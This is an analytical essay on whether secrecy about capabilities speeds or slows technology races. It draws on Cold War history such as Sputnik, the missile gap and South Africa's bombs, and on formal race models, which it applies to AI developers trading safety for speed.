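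Sputnik's launch surprised the American public, which had underestimated Soviet progress, but not the government, as Ryan and Keeley (2017) show from CIA files in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. This contradicts Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write that Washington underestimated Soviet progress and that the launch caught policymakers by surprise. In December 1955, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they moved the date to 1957. Soviet scientists discussed their plans at conferences, and the CIA had a report from July 1957 of one telling a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. The agency did not know the day, and it admitted in a later review that its forecasts had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

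Eisenhower knew that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first, and he accepted the risk. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket over an Army proposal, based on the existing Redstone missile, that could have been ready a year earlier. Vanguard would carry better instruments, keep secret military technology out of a very public project, and leave the missile engineers free to work on missiles. Some of his advisers disagreed. Richard Bissell of the CIA had warned since 1954 that prestige was at stake, and Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

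The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The satellite frightened Americans mainly because of the rocket that carried it. President Eisenhower was calmer, partly because photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew over the Soviet Union, had persuaded him that the Soviets were not far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. In November Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower decided against it. Senators who had not seen the photographs kept accusing him of falling behind, so the government's secrecy about its own intelligence made the public alarm harder to calm.

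After Sputnik, the US government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and set up new science studies and financial aid for students, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents. Congress created the space agency NASA in 1958. The Soviet Union's announcement of a successful ICBM test, less than six weeks before Sputnik, also contributed to the response, and the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

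The first American satellite, which reached orbit in January 1958, is weaker evidence of a reaction. The government had been promising satellites for the Geophysical Year since 1955, and Vanguard was due to launch one in 1958. After Sputnik, the administration let the Army try as well. Vanguard failed on the launch pad in December, and the Army's rocket, a descendant of the Redstone, succeeded eight weeks later. The ICBM programmes also predated Sputnik and already had a higher priority than Vanguard, though Sputnik probably made them larger and more urgent.

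Eisenhower planned to send up reconnaissance satellites, so he hoped to establish that any country could fly a satellite over any other. The Soviet launch of Sputnik gave him that precedent. Sputnik crossed many borders without drawing diplomatic protests, as American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* notes. Three years later, American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union, and the photographs eventually showed how few missiles it had.

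### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM that American analysts called the SS-6. It flew well but was a poor weapon, because its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and develop a smaller successor. The Soviet government kept the size of the force secret, but in February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the world that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles".

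American analysts could track Soviet missile test flights, but they couldn't see the factories or most of the possible launch sites. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. This was their largest overestimate, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Later forecasts, most of them for launchers rather than missiles, fell in stages. The Air Force usually dissented with higher estimates.

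| Date of estimate | Main or CIA forecast for mid-1961 (actual: 4) | Air Force forecast for mid-1961 | Main or CIA forecast for mid-1963 (actual: 91) | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |

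The first reductions came from counting tests. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 tests in all by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was building its force at a deliberate pace and had no crash programme. When Dulles explained the lower numbers to senators in January 1960, many of them suspected that the administration had changed its method to make the problem go away.

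By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range in Kazakhstan. CIA analysts had calculated that a large deployment would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of them. Yet four months later the CIA still forecast 400 missiles for mid-1963. Its analysts reasoned that they had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to conclude that the missiles weren't there.

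On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. Powers had been heading for suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk, where the Soviets were in fact building launchers. In August a satellite called Corona returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were blurry at first, and analysts took a year to settle the question because they had to rule out suspected sites one by one.

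Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), published by the State Department, also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Once analysts could see the launch sites, they could predict the size of the force quite well two years ahead.

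Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States had 40 missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet figure matches the CIA's later count, although the CIA counted launchers rather than missiles. A later State Department estimate places all four SS-6 launchers at a single complex. The American figure depends on the month, because new missiles entered service throughout the year, but the United States did have more. Bird and Bird think it was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

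Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convincing about why the Soviet Union built so few ICBMs. They write that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead. But American analysts blamed the missile itself, and Penkovskiy reported that senior Soviet generals considered the first ICBM a failure. The Soviet Union had already begun developing its successors by then, so the small force of 1961 is weak evidence of how the country leading an arms race behaves when it feels safe.

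### Hiding and bluffing

Khrushchev's bluff worked only because the Soviet Union also hid its missiles, since anyone who could count the launchers would have ignored him. But hiding and bluffing affected the Americans differently.

The timing suggests that the boasts had little effect on the size of the estimates. The agencies produced their highest figures in December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched two satellites. Soviet leaders had been exaggerating their progress since January of that year, but Khrushchev made his claim about mass production more than a year after the estimate. The forecasts then fell while he was still boasting. His words did have some influence inside the CIA, where a June 1959 paper treated the start of mass production as fact, even though little new evidence supported it.

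He had more influence on American politics. Newspapers and politicians repeated and inflated the Soviet claims, and people leaked selected intelligence judgements to support them. The full estimates were secret, so most Americans could not weigh the boasts against the evidence. Opponents of the administration used the boasts to attack Eisenhower, and advocates of a larger military budget used them to ask for money.

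Secrecy did not always lead American analysts to overestimate Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union also hid the medium-range missiles it aimed at Europe, but American estimates of those held up. The September 1961 estimate of 250 to 300 launchers was essentially the same as the June estimate. Analysts had better information about these missiles because the test range was easier to watch and they had followed it for years. They overestimated the number of ICBMs because they knew the missile worked but knew almost nothing about how many there were.

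Given that uncertainty, estimates depended partly on who employed the analysts. In August 1960, the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force, using the same evidence, expected about 200. Both figures were far above the actual number, four. The Air Force would have received much of the money for an American response, and Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the service with the most to gain made the largest estimates. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so they had their own interest in lower estimates.

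### Why the American build-up continued

The United States went from a few dozen ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by the middle of the decade. (Emery-Xu and colleagues say it had passed 1,000 by 1965, which is slightly early. The force levelled off at 1,054 in 1967.) It deployed nearly all of these missiles after learning, by September 1961, that the Soviet Union had very few. This suggests that mistaken fear of the Soviet arsenal was not the only reason for the American programme, which should otherwise have shrunk.

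The United States kept expanding its missile force partly because it had begun the programmes during the scare. By 1961, several ICBM designs were in development and had contractors and supporters in Congress. According to Bird and Bird, the new estimate gave officials their first sound basis in seven years for reorganising weapons purchases, which they did in 1962 and 1963. The force continued to grow after the reorganisation.

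The September 1961 estimate was also less reassuring about the future than about the present. It still held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and that the Soviet Union could build 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. The Air Force did not accept even the low count. An American planner who believed all the new evidence could still expect a large Soviet force by the time missiles ordered in 1961 were in their silos.

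Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave this explanation in a speech in September 1967. He said that American planners knew in 1961 that the Soviet arsenal was small but prepared for the one Soviet industry could have produced. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so many missiles. His account is partly a defence of his own decisions, but it fits the estimates. It suggests that learning a rival's present strength does little to slow a race when the rival's plans stay hidden. By 1964 American analysts expected only 250 to 350 Soviet launchers in mid-1965, about a third of the American force, and the United States kept building towards its target.

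Soviet concealment therefore probably enlarged the American programme between 1957 and 1961, when the government chose what to develop. Its effect on the final number of missiles is much less certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if each side had known the other's strength. The closest thing to a historical test of that idea is the period after 1961, when the United States built faster than before.

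The Soviet Union also built up, from 4 launchers in mid-1961 to 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. Most of the new launchers were for the successor missiles it had been developing since about 1958, so the growth was not simply a response to the Americans calling Khrushchev's bluff.

### South Africa's secret bombs

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six atomic bombs and had since dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the programme as a success for secrecy. By their account, South Africa began work in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without prompting any rival to build bombs or provoking more than a moderate international response. They mistakenly call the weapons thermonuclear. The bombs were fission devices that used enriched uranium, a far simpler technology than the hydrogen bomb.

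The South African case is evidence that hiding prevented a race only if some rival would otherwise have raced, and it's hard to name one. South Africa's government was fighting in Angola against forces backed by Cuban troops and Soviet weapons, and it had hostile relations with most of its neighbours, but none of those neighbours had the industry to make a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the strong enmity between South Africa and the two superpowers, but the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads between them and would not have built more in response to South Africa's six.

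The program was also only partly secret. South Africa refused to let international inspectors into its reactors, and the United States became suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the finding, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the preparations. Two years later an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that resembled a nuclear explosion. Experts still disagree about whether it was one and, if so, which country was responsible.

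Outside governments thus suspected a weapons programme for most of its existence, but they did not know how many bombs South Africa had, or for certain whether it had any. Suspicion alone caused some of the alarm effect in 1977, when rival superpowers cooperated to stop a test. After that, secrecy about the bombs mostly protected South Africa from a stronger response of the same kind. An open test might have brought harsher sanctions or isolation, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list both isolation and retaliation among the risks South Africa faced.

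Concealment thus probably worked for South Africa's government, but not by slowing a race. It may have sped one up in one respect, by helping a new country acquire nuclear weapons under an embargo. The 1993 announcement caused no strategic shock because the bombs no longer existed, so the case can't show how rivals would have reacted to news of a working arsenal.

South Africa built nuclear weapons even though it could see how far behind the leaders it would be, which is hard to reconcile with another argument in the same paper. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that capable countries such as Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of the nuclear race because everyone can see how far behind they would be. But South Africa did not need to catch up, since a few weapons might be enough to frighten an invader or make a friendly power intervene. Countries that stayed out also had other reasons, such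 as access to civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fear of punishment. A visible lead discourages followers mainly when they have to overtake the leader to gain anything.

### When states reveal or conceal a capability

Leaders in the three cases made different choices about what to show. Khrushchev showed off a capability he barely had. Eisenhower hid the U-2 photographs even though revealing them would have helped him at home, and South Africa's leaders hid their bombs until they had dismantled them. Political scientists have tried to explain such choices in general, usually from the point of view of the state that holds the secret.

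Some weapons and intelligence methods work only while an adversary doesn't know about them. Revealing one can impress the adversary, but may also lead it to find a countermeasure. *Conceal or Reveal?* notes that most earlier research therefore concluded that states would seldom reveal such capabilities. The paper argues that this is too simple, because two states that compete for decades without fighting have more to gain from showing their strength.

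Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to signal a secret capability in peacetime if it could duplicate the capability, and so would not lose everything to a countermeasure, and if it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it at all. Eisenhower's decision in November 1957 fits this argument reasonably well, because the United States had no substitute for the U-2 until Corona worked, and the Soviets were already trying to shoot it down. South Africa's choice fits less well, because it mainly feared sanctions, which a government can impose without a military countermeasure.

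Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, raise the risk of technological diffusion, in which other countries acquire the technology. A state that thinks only about how rivals might counter a capability will miss this risk. It may be the larger danger in a race, because a rival that copies the capability becomes a competitor instead of only cancelling an advantage.

A crisis can give a state reason to reveal a secret weapon. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu combine formal models with historical cases and find that a state might do so in three situations. It might reveal the weapon instead of using force, to lower the risk when both sides are threatening war, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. But revealing a weapon does not guarantee the intended reaction. They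 warn, in a passage reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024), that without better planning, American revelations in a crisis would "fall flat" or have unintended consequences.

Some strategists recommend revealing weapons because rivals will react. Mahnken explains in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can conceal a weapon to delay an adversary's response, or reveal part of it so that the adversary wastes money on defences against something it doesn't fully understand. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States used the second tactic against the Soviet Union late in the Cold War, when it unveiled the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. Establishing this would require Soviet documents showing that Moscow spent money it would not otherwise have spent, since air defence was already a very large Soviet programme.

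This advice is not meant to slow a race. Mahnken counts a disclosure as a success when a rival spends more in response. Anyone trying to slow the race would count that as a failure, unless the rival took the money from something more dangerous. So even good evidence that disclosure served a state's interests would not show whether it slowed the race.

Historical cases also suffer from a selection problem, because the secrets that worked best leave few traces. If a state hides a capability and no rival reacts, there may be no dispute or leak for a historian to study. Researchers mostly find secrets that failed, that governments chose to reveal, or that turned up in archives decades later. This could make secrecy look less effective than it is. The bias can also make secrecy look more effective, because a rival's costly overreaction to a suspected weapon is hard to recognise while the truth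 about the weapon remains hidden.

Even U.S. estimates of the missile gap depended on evidence that analysts could easily have missed. In October 1960 a new Soviet ICBM exploded at the test range and killed or injured hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, had died in an air crash, and Soviet newspapers never mentioned the explosion. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the range and that testing had then stopped for three months. They gradually worked out what had happened, with help from spies. The accident became one of the clues that the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-6.

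## Models of races with hidden and known progress

Economists and political scientists use models to study how information affects a race. They specify what each competitor wants, can do and knows, work out its best choice, and then change only what it knows. Historians cannot do this with a real race, for example by rerunning the missile gap with better-informed Americans to see whether they would have built fewer missiles. Several studies compare private information, in which each competitor knows only its own capability, with public information, in which each knows everyone's. A developer that hides its best AI model moves the race toward private information.

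The models' results on secrecy differ largely because they cover different decisions, such as how hard a laboratory works, how much safety it gives up, or whether a state attacks. The numerical examples below are illustrations, not estimates for any real race.

### Doubt about whether the goal is possible

In 1991 the economist Choi published an early model of firms that must keep paying for research without knowing how it will turn out. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir point out in *Designing Dynamic Contests* that Choi assumed firms could see the results of each other's experiments. They drop that assumption in their own model, a contest with two competitors and two stages. The first stage may be impossible, but if it is possible, so is the second, and whoever finishes the second stage first wins the main prize. The competitors cannot see each other's effort or progress. An organiser can see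 their progress and decides when to announce that somebody has finished the first stage.

The announcement encourages the other competitor by showing that the first stage is possible, but also discourages it by revealing that the competitor is behind.

The encouragement effect comes from a simple rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a probability p that a feat is possible. If it is possible, full effort succeeds at an average rate of L times a year, so the chance of still having nothing after t years is exp(−Lt). If the feat is impossible, the laboratory will certainly have nothing. After t years of failure, its belief that the feat is possible should therefore be:

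p·exp(−Lt) / (p·exp(−Lt) + 1 − p)

For example, a laboratory might start with a 50% belief that the feat is possible and set L at 0.5, which means an average wait of two years if it is. After four years of failure, its belief would fall to about 12%. If a rival then visibly succeeded, the belief would jump to 100%, and a laboratory that was about to give up would have a good reason to continue.

The same news raises confidence much less at a laboratory that already has few doubts. A laboratory that is 95% sure before it starts work can gain only five percentage points of confidence, and after four years of failure it would still be about 72% sure. Among AI laboratories that already use similar methods, news of a somewhat better model probably removes little doubt of this kind. News of an ability that nobody expected might remove more.

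Openness can also reveal rivals' failures. If the laboratory in the example can see that an equally hard-working rival has failed for the same four years, it has eight years of failure to learn from, and its belief falls to about 2%. If the rival works in secret, the laboratory has little evidence beyond its own failures, and its belief stays near 12%. Secrecy about failed research can therefore keep a race going when everyone would otherwise have stopped.

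How strong the discouragement effect is depends on the prize and on how much work remains. Suppose one competitor has finished the first stage and everyone knows it. The leader carries on if the prize is at least c/F, where c is the yearly cost of full effort and F is the yearly rate at which full effort completes the final stage. The laggard still has to complete both stages. It carries on only if the prize is at least:

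(c/F)·(1 + (2F + r)/L)

Here r is the yearly discount rate, or how much less a prize is worth if it comes a year later. If effort costs $1 billion a year, each stage takes two years on average and r is 5%, the leader needs a prize of at least $2 billion to keep working and the laggard needs at least $6.2 billion. The laggard therefore drops out when it hears the news if the prize is $4 billion, but keeps working at full effort if the prize is $10 billion. A laboratory that expects an enormous reward from advanced AI would therefore be hard to discourage.

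An early lead also discourages the laggard less than a late lead does. If the final stage took twenty years on average instead of two, the laggard would need a prize only 30% larger than the leader's, rather than about three times as large.

Bimpikis and colleagues compare a contest organiser who announces progress immediately with one who says nothing until somebody has won. Both have the same expected budget, and the organiser who announces progress offers a final prize large enough to keep a competitor working after it learns it is behind. In this model, somebody is more likely to finish if the organiser stays silent, partly because competitors lose faith in the project more slowly. But when somebody does finish, it takes longer on average, because one competitor may have quit without learning that the other had completed the first stage.

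The organiser can do better than immediate disclosure by staying silent for a carefully chosen period and then announcing any progress. This also works better than complete silence when the first stage looks unlikely to be possible and the second would take much longer. But this organiser wants the innovation, so the result is of limited use to anyone hoping to slow a race. Also, in AI the leader, rather than an organiser, decides what to announce, and it has its own interests.

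### When a leader keeps quiet

In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), two firms choose whether to reveal their progress. Each needs two breakthroughs to win a patent, and both know that the patent is achievable. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without giving away the method, for example by releasing a video of a working prototype, but it can't prove that it hasn't made one.

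In a simpler version where both firms see everything, a firm without a breakthrough works less once its rival has one, while a firm that already has a breakthrough works harder once its rival catches up. If the prize is worth 1, the cost of effort is half the square of the effort, and the firms hardly discount the future, a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort from 0.36 to 0.25 when its rival makes one. A firm with a breakthrough raises its effort from 0.38 to 0.67 when its rival catches up.

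When progress is private, a leader deciding whether to announce a breakthrough has to guess which kind of rival it faces. Kocourek finds numerically that the leader announces at once only if research is difficult, since the rival will then probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, the leader never announces, because the rival will soon catch up and would then compete harder. At moderate difficulty, each firm would prefer the other to announce first. A firm that announces loses an informational advantage, since its rival learns of its progress and has no reason to reveal anything in return.

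AI developers whose followers are only a few months behind seem closer to the easy case, in which Kocourek's leader would keep quiet. If such a developer announces a withheld AI model anyway, it may have a motive that Kocourek's analysis leaves out, such as attracting investors or warning a government.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, give a different reason to conceal a breakthrough: a rival that doesn't know it is behind may waste its time. In their model, two firms can each develop a product with an old technology or look for a new one that would speed up development. Both firms know that the new technology can be found, so there is no encouragement effect.

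Suppose two firms are racing to build a product. The old technology takes four and a half years on average, while the new one takes an average of two years to find and one more to use. Both firms start by looking for the new technology because it is faster on average. Firm A finds it first. If Firm B keeps looking, it has about a 17% chance of winning. If it switches to the old technology, its chance rises to about 18%, because it would probably not have time to find and use the new one before Firm A finishes. Firm A therefore has a reason to hide its discovery, so that Firm B keeps looking.

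Firm A could instead patent the technology and charge Firm B for using it. Kim and Poggi find that firms may prefer concealment when winning is very valuable and a patent protects poorly against a rival that independently made the same discovery. When patents are strong or the prize is moderate, the firms may disclose and license the technology, which lets both move faster.

In the example, the race lasts 1.5 years on average if the first firm to find the new technology shares it immediately. It lasts 1.82 years if Firm B learns of the discovery but can't use it, and 1.83 years if Firm B learns nothing. Nearly all the delay comes from withholding the method, and hiding the discovery adds less than a week. Other numbers would give a different split, but an AI developer could cause most of the delay by announcing a model and keeping its training methods secret.

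### Giving up safety to win

A race can become more dangerous even if nobody works harder, because teams can also compete by cutting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

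A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how bad it is for one team if another wins safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, and cutting corners on safety matters little by comparison. When µ is small, a slightly reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

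In an example with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the leader has a capability of 0.6. Under private information, the leader doesn't know how close its rival is and chooses a safety level of 0.4. It wins, with a 60% risk of disaster. Under public information, its choice depends on the gap. If the rival's capability is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. If the rival's capability is 0.5, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

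The leader stops cutting safety at 0.2 because its rival then has nothing to gain by overtaking it. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 20% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.1. In general, the leader's safety under public information is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

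Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster for n teams. In the formulas, a stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster when µ is small | Risk of disaster when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability (private) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)a), if µ < a | aⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability (public) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

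With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | What teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | Private | 56% | 19% | 5% |
| Two | Public | 42% | 23% | 12% |
| Five | Nothing | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Five | Private | 72% | 44% | 4% |
| Five | Public | 67% | 45% | 27% |

With two teams, public information is safer than private information when µ is 1 and more dangerous when µ is 2. The two risks are equal, at 27%, when µ is about 1.67. The order changes because the private risk falls faster as µ grows. Under private information, only teams with low capability take large risks, so a dangerous winner appears only if every team has low capability, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, a dangerous winner appears whenever the best two teams are close in capability, however capable they are. With two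 teams, raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the private risk by three quarters but the public risk by only about half.

Higher enmity favours secrecy. At an enmity of 1, two teams face a 67% risk under both private and public information when µ is 1. When µ is 2, the risk is 33% under private information and 42% under public information. Sharing can be safer when both enmity and µ are low, as Armstrong and colleagues explain in the body of their report. Their abstract's conclusion that more information increases the danger is therefore too simple for the choice between private and public information.

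Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model, and with two teams and enmity 0.5 it removes the risk in all three columns. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. AI developers now test their own models extensively and know what they have, so hiding those models from rivals can at best produce private information.

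These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. The model also has no budgets or dates. It can show whether competitors would sacrifice safety, which is one sign of a more intense race, but not whether they would finish sooner.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend this model to races between two states in which the weaker one sometimes gets lucky. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but better performance only improves its odds. The chance that state i beats state j is:

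exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how likely a small lead in performance is to win the race. If one state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong's version.

In the main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At very low decisiveness, neither public nor hidden information is dangerous, because cutting corners barely improves a state's chances.

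Luck makes the biggest difference to rivals who know that they are level. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises such a rival's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points when m is 20, but by only half a point when m is 2. Both rivals therefore become much more careful as decisiveness falls, and knowing that they are level, which made public information so dangerous, becomes less dangerous. Luck matters less to rivals who know that they are far apart, because they already have less reason to cut corners.

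When each state knows only its own progress, it faces a range of possible rivals, most of which are not exactly level with it. As luck becomes more important, its incentive to cut corners therefore changes more slowly than it would if progress were known. A weak state still takes large risks because it will probably lose otherwise, and the larger role of luck sometimes lets it win.

The threshold of 6 applies only to the values in that simulation, which stops at a decisiveness of 20. When luck plays no part, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information for the same µ and enmity. So the extra danger from public information in the simulation should disappear again in that case. In other races, such as one with five teams and a µ of 4, the formulas give a large gap between the two risks.

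Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a new field, when researchers may be searching in the wrong place, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. They conclude that openness is safer in the early stages and secrecy in the final stages. By that reasoning, secrecy would be safer in a race to make larger and better versions of familiar AI models, and openness would be safer in a search for a new approach. But they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, which makes the advice difficult to use.

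They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This version may be closer to the AI race, because AI developers all run powerful models before anyone has won. When the loser's precautions matter too, each state takes fewer precautions because it gets less of the benefit from them. Suppose states know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally. Each state then chooses 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted, unless it was already at the maximum. A careful state also becomes less careful when its rival minds disasters less.

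A large, visible gap may not lower the risk if the sides are bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Attacking before a rival succeeds

States can attack a rival before it catches up, which firms usually cannot do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that can invest in a large, rapid increase in military power. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to build up its strength before its adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

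Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider a rival whose programme everyone knows about but whose progress is uncertain. One state already has a new weapon. It can attack now, while it has the advantage, or accept concessions and risk the rival getting the weapon too. The rival can offer concessions today but can't credibly promise to stay modest once it is stronger. The state with the weapon attacks if:

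h·(δ/(1 − δ))·(p₁ − p₂ − c₁ − c₂) > 1 − p₁ + c₁

Here h is the chance that the rival gets the weapon in the coming year, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. The state's chance of winning a war is p₁ while it alone has the weapon and p₂ once both have it. The yearly costs of war to the state and its rival, as shares of what they are fighting over, are c₁ and c₂. The left side is the loss the state expects to prevent by fighting, and the right side is what it gives up this year by fighting instead of accepting the largest possible concession.

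Suppose the state would win a war with 90% probability now and 50% later, each side would lose a tenth of the stake to war every year, and δ is 0.95. The state then attacks if it thinks its rival has more than about a 5% chance of succeeding within a year. If it can watch the rival's progress perfectly, it can wait to attack until success is imminent. If it sees nothing and estimates the chance at 4% every year, it never attacks. A rival with that chance each year would get the weapon within ten years about a third of the time.

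Secrecy therefore helps the state that is catching up and may prevent a war. Bas and Coe note that this state can't get the same result by claiming that its progress is slow, because it would make that claim whether or not it was true. Inspections could make the claim believable, but a state making rapid progress would want to delay them.

The two models differ on secrecy mainly because different things are hidden in each. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state can hide its decision to arm, so its adversary may fear a programme that doesn't exist. In Bas and Coe's model, the programme is known, and hiding its progress makes success less likely to look imminent. Rivals know that the major AI companies are training better models, so those companies resemble the second case. A secret government project would be closer to the first. The 2025 proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage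 face a related difficulty, because the threat is most useful if the state making it can tell when to act.

Better monitoring may not solve this problem. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state whose efforts and progress toward nuclear weapons vary over time, while its adversary can observe them only imperfectly. The state may acquire weapons by surprise, or the adversary may start a preventive war that it might regard as a mistake if it knew the truth. They find that improving monitoring to reduce the spread of nuclear weapons can instead encourage it.

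All of these results about war assume that an attack would work well enough to be worth launching. Bas and Coe also assume that the states can't enforce an arms control agreement. They made this assumption partly because outsiders could barely monitor the early nuclear programmes they discuss. If states could verify each other's AI development, they might have an alternative to both secrecy and attack.

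### What the models leave out

The models mostly separate news of a breakthrough from the knowledge needed to copy it. In Kocourek's model, firms can announce success without helping their rivals, and in Kim and Poggi's, a patent controls who may use the new technology. A real announcement may reveal which approach worked, or draw attention to the employees who know how it was done. Bas and Coe allow for some of this by assuming that a state is at least as likely to get a weapon after its rival has it as before. But in their model, the rival can't reduce that chance by keeping better secrets.

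Spying also means that information can be neither fully private nor fully public. A developer may hide a model from the public while a rival state reads the developer's internal documents. Like Stalin, the rival may not fully trust what its spies obtain. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, either all teams know everyone's capability exactly or each team knows only its own.

The models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. also fix what competitors know before the race begins. A real leader chooses what to reveal, so its rivals can draw conclusions from its silence. Silence suggests that a developer has nothing to announce if developers usually announce their best models, but a rival may suspect a hidden lead if they often hide them. The models by Kocourek and by Kim and Poggi let firms choose whether to disclose, but include no trade-off between safety and speed. Secrecy may also make an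 agreement harder to reach. Armstrong et al. suggest building trust as one way to reduce enmity, but warn that secrecy can interfere with it.

Competitors in these models can be uncertain or unlucky, but they start with the correct odds and interpret the evidence properly. A bluff like Khrushchev's could not fool them, and an air force could not overestimate its enemy for years. The models therefore probably understate the danger of secrecy between real rivals who misjudge each other. They could instead overstate it if real rivals tend to underestimate a hidden leader and take their time.

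Most of the models have only two competitors. In the contest that Bimpikis and colleagues describe, the leader has no rivals left if the laggard drops out, but a leading AI company probably would. Armstrong's formulas allow for more teams. When µ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk far more than letting teams see each other's capabilities does. The risk rises from 19% to 44% under private information and from 23% to 45% under public information.

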